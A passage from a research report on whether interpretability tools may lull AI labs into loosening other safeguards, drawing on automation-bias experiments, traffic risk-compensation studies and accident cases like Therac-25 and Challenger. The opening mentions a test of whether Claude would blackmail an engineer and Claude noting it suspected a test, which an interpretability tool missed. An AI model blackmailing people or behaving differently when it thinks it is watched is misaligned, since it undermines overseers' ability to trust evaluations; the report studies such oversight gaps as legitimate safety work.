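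In the same experiment, during a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote down its suspicion that this was a test more often than the NLA method flagged it. The researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long response, but even the NLA texts for words right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. If Claude hadn't written the suspicion down, nobody would have known that the NLA texts had missed it.

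Anthropic's researchers deal with invented content by trusting themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions. They found that recurring claims were more likely to be true, but could test this only for claims about the passage, not claims about the model's thinking.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the inventions directly. At the end of training, they briefly had a language model reward true claims about the passage and penalise false ones. Checkable claims became much more accurate, but the NLA texts became vague and full of hedges if this went on too long. The reward covered only claims that the language model could verify, which left out claims about the intentions of the model being studied. Someone who sees an NLA get the checkable details right may start to trust its reports of those intentions too.

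## Experiments on people who rely on explanations and automated aids

Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to explanations and advice from automated systems. Most participants were members of the public or doctors, but some were data scientists using interpretability tools to examine models. Their behaviour is the closest evidence in this report on the second step of the worry, that people take a tool's reading as assurance.

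Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used a type of model whose parts can be plotted one by one, and others used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Both tools were simpler than those for language models.

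The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. Another saw the spike, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

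Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them plots with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs looked the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable. But few of them said they were suspicious, and they rated the model as ready for use about as often as people who saw the real plots. Across the survey, about two thirds of participants gave it a favourable rating.

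Everyone in both studies had an interpretability tool, so the results can't show whether people would have caught more problems without one. Participants' confidence had some basis, since those who felt surest that they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately. Participants with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model.

Practitioners did better with a different tool in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), where most of the ten machine-learning practitioners successfully used it to answer questions about a model, despite struggling with ideas such as prior probabilities. The researchers recommended good tutorials even for experienced users. Kaur and colleagues had provided tutorials too, but for each plot, at most 6 per cent of their survey participants could accurately describe what the scores meant.

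People may be worst at judging whether they understood an explanation when the explanation is wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied the correctness of explanations that people used to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched how well they predicted the decisions only when the explanations were fully correct. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

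### Explanations and wrong answers

People can also understand how a model works and still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of flats with help from a simple model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some people saw the model's workings, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom.

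In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a model priced one flat far too high because it had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's workings gave estimates closer to that price than people who didn't. The effect was modest, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations judging by the test statistics. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout. Yet people who saw the workings of the simplest model were the best at predicting what price it would give.

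In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide when to accept an AI's answer. More than 1,500 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

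On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely offset each other in the average. Both effects also appeared on the law school questions.

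The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues think this may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For some participants, one of the researchers picked out the phrases in each review that best supported an answer. On the beer reviews, people who got these explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, though more of them found its help useful (70 per cent, compared with 57 per cent). A lab therefore can't judge an interpretability tool by asking its staff whether it helps them.

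An explanation may reassure people even if it has no content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested a program that recommended food. They split people into three groups, which received a real explanation, a "placebic" one that conveyed no information, or none. Placebic explanations produced levels of trust similar to those from real ones. But only 30 people took part, which is too few to establish that the two kinds of explanation produce equal trust.

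A different experiment had the opposite result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Most people have opinions about songs, which may have made them harder to sway. The result may not carry over to interpretability tools, because hardly anyone has an intuition about what an activation in a language model means.

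### Wrong advice to experts

Experts also follow wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly:

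| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Experience helped, but even the best group lost nearly half its accuracy. According to the review, the figures don't apply directly to hospitals because the AI product was invented.

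If safety reviewers reacted like this, a tool could raise risk without anyone dropping a safeguard. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers miss 18 per cent of a model's flaws on their own and 55 per cent after a tool has wrongly given the model a clean reading, much like the very experienced radiologists. Suppose also that the tool misses 40 per cent of flaws and that the reviewers act on every alarm. If the reviewers judged the model before seeing the reading, and they and the tool failed independently, about 7 per cent of flaws would get past both. If they saw the reading first, 22 per cent would get past both, which is more than the 18 per cent the reviewers would miss with no tool.

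Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine doctors looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the share rated unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. The study had only three doctors at each level of experience, and doctors who resist false alarms may still not notice what a tool has missed.

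People also rely more on automated advice when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review finds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is a concern for interpretability because its readings are especially hard to check.

*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that fluent, assured language might make automation bias worse, though the studies it covers didn't test this directly. If so, people using NLAs would be more prone to automation bias than people using tools that produce lists of numbers.

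People can also rely on an aid too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In the pricing experiments, too, people would have done better on average by following the model than by adjusting its predictions. The evidence therefore shows that people are poor at telling when to trust automated aids, not that they always trust them too much.

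### Loss of skill

A precaution can weaken even if nobody drops it, because people can get worse at carrying it out. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues suggested that this can happen quickly. It covered four colonoscopy centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel, and compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

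Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, found the result surprising and suspected that over-reliance was part of the reason. One possible mechanism, according to Zhou, is that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when they use such a system. She also warns that the patients examined before and after differed, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

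A later trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across in 31.9 per cent of examinations before the AI period, 39.5 per cent during it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' rates before and after the AI period were practically the same. Experienced doctors' rate stayed between 27 and 28 per cent throughout.

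Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a third study as reassuring because detection without AI didn't decline over its three years. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

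The Polish result is more relevant to a lab that keeps using its tools. If researchers got used to an interpretability tool flagging suspicious behaviour, they might read transcripts less carefully when it flagged nothing. The colonoscopy studies make that a reasonable concern, but their results conflict too much to support a prediction.

### What reduces over-reliance

Asking people for their own judgement first is a promising remedy. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price all twelve flats before they heard about the model. Afterwards, people who saw the model's workings were as good at correcting its mistakes as people who didn't. The researchers think people were more likely to notice the odd flats when they couldn't see the model's numbers. The experiment didn't test the remedy directly, because nobody in it saw the model first.

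Bansal and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the AI gives its answer only after the person has answered, or explains itself only when it disagrees. They cite earlier work in which such methods helped, although people and AI together still didn't beat the better of the two working alone. People who have to finish the task before seeing the AI's answer also can't use the AI to work faster.

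The best-tested remedy is to point out unusual cases. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warned a random half of 800 people that a flat had an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the warning moved further from the model's inflated price, and seeing the model's workings no longer made a significant difference. A safety team usually wouldn't know which inputs were odd, as the researchers did with the flats, though a large reconstruction error could be a partial warning.

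Showing people an aid's errors early also seems to reduce reliance. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each book review whether they had been right, and one participant reported giving up on the AI's advice after two wrong answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the flats that the model priced badly last because people trust a model less once they have seen it fail. Neither team compared early errors with late ones, and people who see early errors might overreact and ignore good advice. Still, a lab could easily show its reviewers some planted flaws that its tool had missed.

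Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they didn't become significantly more accurate overall. They had more reason to doubt the AI but still had to work out the right answer themselves, and they saw no argument for another answer when the AI was confidently wrong.

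General warnings look weaker. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes an Aalto University experiment in which people recognised letters better when they thought an AI was helping, even if the researchers had told them it was unreliable. Dratsch has suggested showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities can't be enough, because explanations still swayed Bansal's participants towards the AI's mistakes even though they could see its confidence.

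### From short tasks to release decisions

Most of these experiments tested individuals making decisions in seconds or minutes, with little at stake. A team deciding whether to release a model has weeks, has colleagues who can object, and can check a surprising result with another method. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think data scientists or domain experts might behave differently from the public, and Bansal and colleagues say the same about experts in high-stakes work. These experiments therefore don't show how large the effects would be at AI labs.

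In some ways a release decision is harder than the tasks in these studies. Bansal's participants learned after every review whether they had been right, while a safety team may never learn that a tool missed a problem. Radiologists can build up years of experience with mammograms, but no one has had that long with the newest interpretability tools. Colleagues also add less protection if they all see the tool's result before forming their own views.

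People can read the evidence correctly and still let an automated estimate decide what they do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors rated breast scans and then chose a plan for each patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong, their plan followed it in 19.4 per cent of the cases they had rated correctly. The reverse, a wrong rating with the right plan, happened in only 4.3 per cent. These were trainees in a simulation, but someone who signs off on a model's release is often further from the evidence than they were.

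Taylor and colleagues ran a related test, an auditing game, with AI researchers as the auditors. The auditors were more uncertain about their probes than overconfident in them, perhaps because they knew another team was trying to fool them. The game measured whether the auditors classified the models correctly, but not whether a clean result made them more willing to release a model.

Researchers also use their own judgement as the standard for interpretability tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that people often treat human judgements of explanations as the gold standard, but that collecting them is too slow for automated research. The paper instead tests whether an AI system could reproduce the explanations in six published circuit studies. If the human researchers had accepted an incomplete explanation, as happened with the networks trained on abstract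 algebra, a system that repeated it would score well.

A lab could test its own reviewers more directly by giving two groups the same behavioural evidence about models with and without planted flaws, and giving one group a clean interpretability reading as well. It could then compare how often each group approved a flawed model or agreed to shorten testing.

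## Field studies of whether protection makes people take more risk

An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show whether people drop other precautions after months with a new protection. Traffic researchers have studied this for decades by comparing how people drive, and how often they crash, with and without a safety device. Their studies don't involve AI, but they provide statistics on the third and fourth steps of the worry, in which people who feel protected loosen a precaution and total risk rises.

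### Using up the protection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment, such as seat belts and padded instrument panels, that US regulators had started to require in cars in the 1960s. He used accident data from before the rules to project how many people would have died without them. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that Peltzman concluded the rules had not reduced road deaths. He found that some of the danger had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that there were more accidents that damaged only property.

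Peltzman reasoned that driving fast saves time but raises the risk of death. A seat belt reduces that risk, so a rational driver will drive faster. The theory doesn't predict how much of the protection drivers will offset this way. When Crandall and Graham repeated the analysis in 1984 with more years of data and more variables, they found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars.

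The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. Under this theory, a safety device has no lasting effect unless it changes the target. Supporters point to Sweden, which switched to driving on the right in 1967. Road deaths fell sharply while drivers found the roads frightening, then returned to their earlier rate within about a year. Critics object that Wilde never explained how people set their target or how anyone could measure it.

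Peltzman allows compensation of any size, while Wilde expects it to be practically complete. But even complete compensation only returns people to the risk they started with, and the fourth step of the worry requires them to end up at greater risk than before.

Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which safety falls when people's sense of safety grows more than their actual safety does. For example, clearing the view at a junction may encourage drivers to speed up so much that accidents increase. A lab that believes its interpretability tool misses 1 per cent of flaws, when it misses 40 per cent, would face the same risk.

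Protection can also lead people to take more risk when the danger falls on someone else. Drivers' seat belts did not protect the pedestrians in Peltzman's study, and the people who decide to release an AI model share the danger with a public that has no say in the decision.

### The break-even point

Total risk is exposure multiplied by the risk per unit of exposure. For a driver, exposure might be the number of times they follow another car too closely. If a safeguard cuts the risk each time by a fraction r, and the driver then does it g times as often:

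new total risk / old total risk = g(1 − r)

If protection reduces the risk of an action by a fraction r, and people then take that action g times as often, total risk rises only when g is greater than 1/(1 − r). If r is 50 per cent, a driver would have to follow too closely more than twice as often as before to be worse off. A driver who followed too closely 50 per cent more often would still face 25 per cent less risk than before.

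For a lab, exposure can stand for the number of dangerous flaws that get past the other safeguards and reach the interpretability check. The fraction r is then the share of those flaws that the check catches:

| Flaws the check misses | Cut in risk (r) | Increase in exposure that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 100 times |
| 40% | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 85% | 15% | 1.18 times |

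A small increase in the flaws that other safeguards let through can cancel the benefit of a weak check. If the check misses 85 per cent of flaws, total risk rises once that increase reaches 18 per cent. In the earlier example, dropping the monitor let through ten times as many flaws. The lab would have thought this was well within the limit, which is 100 times as many for a check that misses 1 per cent of flaws. The true miss rate was 40 per cent, so the limit was only 2.5 times as many.

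Traffic researchers have an equivalent way to describe what happens in practice:

actual improvement = (1 + f) × expected improvement

The expected improvement is what engineers predict if nobody changes their behaviour. When f is zero, people haven't reacted. Between −1 and 0, riskier behaviour has cancelled part of the expected improvement, at −1 it has cancelled all of it, and below −1 the safety measure has made things worse. For the driver in the example who follows too closely 50% more often, f is −0.5.

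Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) sorts traffic measures by their value of f and includes a few that seem to have backfired. In one five-year study, cars hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. The paint seems to have made pedestrians feel safe although drivers were no more careful. Slower or less attentive people may have preferred the painted crossings, which would explain part of the difference.

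Traffic lights in Israel blinked green for two or three seconds before turning yellow, to give drivers time to stop. Crashes increased, perhaps because drivers used the warning to try to get through before the light turned red, and some then changed their minds and braked. People can likewise use information from an interpretability tool either to be more careful or to move faster.

### Anti-lock brakes on Munich taxis

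Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. On test tracks, cars with these brakes stopped sooner and avoided obstacles better. A German researcher estimated from crash records that fitting them to every car could prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study in real traffic by Aschenbrenner, Biehl and their colleagues. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Without random assignment, cautious or reckless drivers might have chosen one kind of car. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Following Wilde, they predicted that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run, because they would not change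 how much risk the drivers accepted.

The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and drove with a shorter view of the road ahead. They also braked extremely hard more often and caused more "traffic conflicts", where someone has to act quickly to avoid a collision.

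In another year of records from the same company, the two groups again had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads. The researchers identified six ways drivers had compensated. One was paying less attention because they felt safer, and another was overestimating how much the brakes protected them in certain conditions.

This is strong evidence that protection can make people take more risk, but weaker evidence that it can raise total risk, because the accident rates hardly differed. Researchers also disagree about how severe the accidents were. Science Serving Society reports that the extra crashes were less severe than those the brakes prevented, so the brakes still reduced harm, though by less than expected. Vrolix, drawing partly on Wilde's account, reports no difference in severity.

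Taxi drivers in Oslo followed other cars more closely when they had anti-lock brakes, at an average gap of 2.2 seconds instead of 2.8. They may be more inclined than most drivers to take extra risks when they have better brakes, since they can earn more by finishing trips sooner. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lent six specially equipped cars to other drivers for two months at a time, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without, and found that the brakes didn't lead people to drive faster or brake harder. But a month may have been too short for their habits to change.

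Accident totals alone can't show whether protection makes people take more risk. NHTSA's *Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program* notes studies in which extra single-vehicle crashes almost cancelled the benefit of anti-lock brakes, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people drove more recklessly. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women with anti-lock brakes, even those who knew about the brakes, and suggested that younger men might be physically better able to use them. In American data, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 per cent less likely to run into the car in front on wet roads but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stopped faster than the cars following them.

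The Munich researchers could tell that drivers compensated for added protection by taking more risk because they observed how people drove as well as counting accidents. Finding out whether a lab compensates would similarly require tracking its testing time and monitoring, along with how often its models caused harm.

### Seat belts

Seat belts are a good test of Peltzman's theory because they protect only people inside the car. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die. That seemed to happen in Britain after a seat belt law took effect in 1983. Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by about 8 per cent among pedestrians and 13 per cent among cyclists. They cautioned that something other than the law might have caused the increases.

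Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) was a better test, using data from every US state from 1983 to 1997. Earlier researchers had often lacked figures on how many people wore belts. Even with those figures, belt use and deaths can rise together without belts making anyone careless, because people are more likely to wear a belt when driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at changes in belt use caused by new laws, which they could isolate because states had passed their laws at different times.

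They found that belts clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. They could reproduce some of the earlier evidence for compensation, but only when they left out the correction for danger. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), Anderson and colleagues reproduced the estimates for people inside cars, and then added data up to 2019.

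A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a small effect. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so even a 10 per cent increase would have meant 500 more deaths. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. A lab or a regulator could likewise overestimate a safeguard's benefit, even if nobody took more risk because of it.

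Some drivers probably do take a little more risk when they wear a seat belt. In a Dutch experiment, people who didn't normally wear seat belts drove faster on a motorway when researchers made them wear one, and later tended to follow other cars more closely. If most drivers had reacted strongly, though, the effect should have been visible in the American death figures.

### Bicycle helmets

Of the 23 studies reviewed in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018), 18 didn't support the claim, often made by opponents of helmet laws, that helmets make cyclists reckless. Three had mixed results and two supported it. The two supporting studies came from the same laboratory, and one of them measured risk-taking by having participants inflate a balloon on a computer screen.

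In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without. For instance, they were less likely to have been drinking. But careful people may be more likely to buy a helmet, so these comparisons can't show whether helmets changed how people behaved. The same problem would affect a survey of AI labs. Labs with the best interpretability tools might do the most behavioural testing, yet still do less than they would without the tools.

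Only three of the studies observed the same cyclists first without a helmet and then with one, and none of these supported risk compensation. One of the three, whose result has been interpreted in different ways, found that Norwegian cyclists who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without them, while those who weren't used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues argue that slowing down without a helmet isn't evidence of speeding up with one. That's fair, but the regular wearers might have sped up gradually when they first got their helmets, which a short experiment couldn't detect.

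Protection may even make people more careful. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who chose their own safety target and then also used their turn signals and seat belts more. Drivers in the comparison group met the target too, but didn't improve in these other ways. Garza and colleagues think having a choice made the difference. If so, researchers who adopt an interpretability tool because they are worried about a model might become more careful in other ways too.

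### Why brakes and helmets might differ

Vrolix cites several studies that found drivers compensate more, by taking more risk, for devices that prevent accidents, such as anti-lock brakes, than for devices that reduce injuries, such as airbags. One likely reason is that drivers notice improved brakes every time they slow down but get no feedback from an airbag until they crash. Some researchers, however, found that drivers of cars with airbags were more aggressive.

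An interpretability check is more like the brakes, since a lab uses it to prevent harm and sees its results often. But drivers learn how well their brakes work by using them, whereas a lab could grow more confident each time the tool found no problem, even though the tool's miss rate hadn't changed.

### Cruise control and attention

Adaptive cruise control is a closer comparison because it takes over part of watching the road. It measures the distance to the car in front and adjusts the speed to keep a gap the driver chose. The driver still has to steer and watch for anything the system can't handle.

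The adaptive cruise control systems of the 1990s couldn't detect stationary objects. In a simulator study by Nilsson, drivers approached a queue of stopped cars. Those using adaptive cruise control reacted too late and crashed into the queue more often than those driving without it, even though they had been told about the system's limits. Nilsson suggested that they had expected the system to handle the situation.

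In another study, Stanton and colleagues found no difference in speed or following distance between drivers with the system and drivers without it. But when the system failed, 4 of the 12 drivers hit the car in front. Someone who watched only the normal driving would have concluded that the system had not made drivers less careful.

Rudin-Brown and Parker measured attention more directly with 18 drivers on a closed track. The drivers had to press the brake pedal when they saw the brake lights of the car ahead. They were about 33 per cent less likely to press it within a safe time when using adaptive cruise control. The effect was strongest in drivers who scored high on a test of excitement-seeking.

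These were small studies in simulators or on test tracks, so they can't show how many crashes the systems cause or prevent on real roads. They are still the most relevant to interpretability because the drivers relied on a tool to notice danger for them, as a safety team might when reading transcripts.

### When a lab would be likely to compensate

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury prevention researcher James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on risk compensation. Vrolix summarises the four conditions he used to judge when to expect it:

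- people notice the protection;
- it affects them, for example by making a task easier or making them feel safer;
- they have a motive to change their behaviour;
- they are free to change it.

Hedlund derived these conditions from everyday injuries, so applying them to an AI lab is an inference. Suppose a lab is about to release a model, a competitor is close behind, and an interpretability audit has found no problems.

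The lab's managers would notice the protection, since they had commissioned the audit and would read its result. Whether it made them feel safer would depend on how well they understood the tool. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game were wary of their probes, but a manager who saw only a one-line summary might be much less wary.

A lab has a motive to cut testing and monitoring, because each extra week of testing could lose it customers and monitoring costs money for as long as the model is in use. A taxi driver who takes a corner too fast saves a few seconds and risks their own safety, whereas a lab could gain far more and other people would bear part of the risk.

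The lab would also have a good deal of freedom, because the EU's code of practice calls for a safety margin but lets the developer judge whether it is large enough. Within those limits, a lab can shorten its own testing or give reviewers fewer transcripts to read.

All four conditions could therefore hold, which makes compensation plausible but doesn't show how large it would be. Drivers can speed up without thinking, while shortening a test programme usually requires someone to propose it and someone else to agree, which gives colleagues a chance to object. They have less chance to object to gradual changes, such as reviewers paying less attention, because nobody has to approve them.

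Vrolix also describes the traffic researcher Rune Elvik's point that people are more likely to compensate for a new safety measure when they were already taking care because of the danger it reduces. For example, drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when someone widens it. This suggests that a lab would first loosen the precautions it adopted because nobody could see inside its models, such as long behavioural testing before release.

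Freedom is probably the easiest of Hedlund's four conditions to change. A lab could set a minimum testing period that no interpretability result can shorten. This would waste some time if the tool turned out to be as good as the lab hoped, but the lab could revise the rule once it had measured the tool's miss rate.

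## Accident investigations in which partial understanding replaced a safeguard

Traffic statistics can show that people took more risk, but not how an organisation came to give up a precaution. Accident investigators can often reconstruct that from letters, emails and meeting minutes. In four well-known cases, involving a radiation machine, two space shuttles and a bank, people relied on a partial analysis of a system and went without a safeguard that might have prevented the harm.

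### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped develop the Therac-20, which had a computer for convenience but relied on separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent a dangerous beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL relied on software for much of this protection in the new machine and decided not to duplicate all the old hardware.

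AECL had some reason to trust the software. Parts of it came from earlier machines, and the company said it had tested the hardware and software over many years. In March 1983 it carried out a safety analysis, using a diagram of how separate failures could combine to cause an accident. The analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained, so the number covered faults in the computer's hardware but not in the software that now protected patients. As in Ord and colleagues' example of an unsound argument, nearly all the risk came from what the calculation might have missed.

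Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave six patients massive overdoses. Investigators know most about the two at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. In both cases the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. If an operator made this correction during the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets, the software could miss part of the change. The machine then moved its equipment into position for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays, which need about 100 times as much current.

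The first patient should have received a radiation dose of 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he could have received between 16,500 and 25,000. The machine's display showed an underdose because the beam had overwhelmed its dose sensors. Both patients died from their overdoses.

The clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 500 patients without an accident is compatible with a serious accident rate as high as about one patient in 170.

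The missing hardware could have protected patients. The Therac-20 had the same software error, but it never harmed a patient because the machine's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the machine sometimes blew fuses three times a week when new students were learning to use it, and a physicist there traced the problem to the software error.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, though its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They changed how the machine checked the switch, and AECL told hospitals that this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The clearest record of people taking this claim as assurance comes from a hospital in Yakima, Washington. A consultant and Canadian regulators wanted a separate device to check the position of the beam equipment, but AECL didn't add one then.

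That December, a patient at Yakima developed an unexplained skin reaction after treatment. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". AECL had also told the hospital, wrongly, that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital went on using the machine, which overdosed a second patient there about a year later. The physicist wrote this account after the second overdose and had a motive to emphasise the staff's reliance on AECL. But AECL's claim is on record, and the staff could not test it themselves.

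AECL eventually agreed to add an independent hardware shutdown and a sensor that showed the position of the equipment.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets.

On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, engineers had found that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. NASA officials concluded from these two results that the rings had "a safety factor of three".

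The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, explained what was wrong with this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. A safety factor compares the load that breaks a part with the load that engineers expect it to carry:

safety factor = load that causes failure / expected load

A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode at all, and nobody fully understood why they did, so the depth of the damage on one flight didn't show how deep it could be on the next.

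NASA's mathematical model of the erosion assumed that its depth depended on the heat reaching the rubber, raised to the power of 0.58. That exponent came from fitting a line to data on a similar material, and some of the data points were double or half the values on the line. So if the model predicted erosion of one third of the radius, two thirds would have been quite possible. That would reduce the supposed safety factor from three to 1.5, and a further error of 50 per cent would eliminate the remaining margin.

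The strength of the gas stream was another source of error because it depended on holes that formed unpredictably in the putty around the joint. Gas had also leaked past rings that had eroded only partly or not at all, so the depth of erosion wasn't a reliable measure of how close a ring was to failing.

NASA stopped requiring the seals to work as designed and kept flying without waiting for engineers to fix them. Two of its engineers had urged a redesign of the joint in 1977, according to Physics Today, and by 1985 problems with the seals were appearing regularly. Feynman found that officials kept accepting the risk because the shuttle had survived it before, which he compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

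Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers at about 1 in 100. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed. Feynman thought special care might reduce the failure rate of such rockets to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

### Columbia

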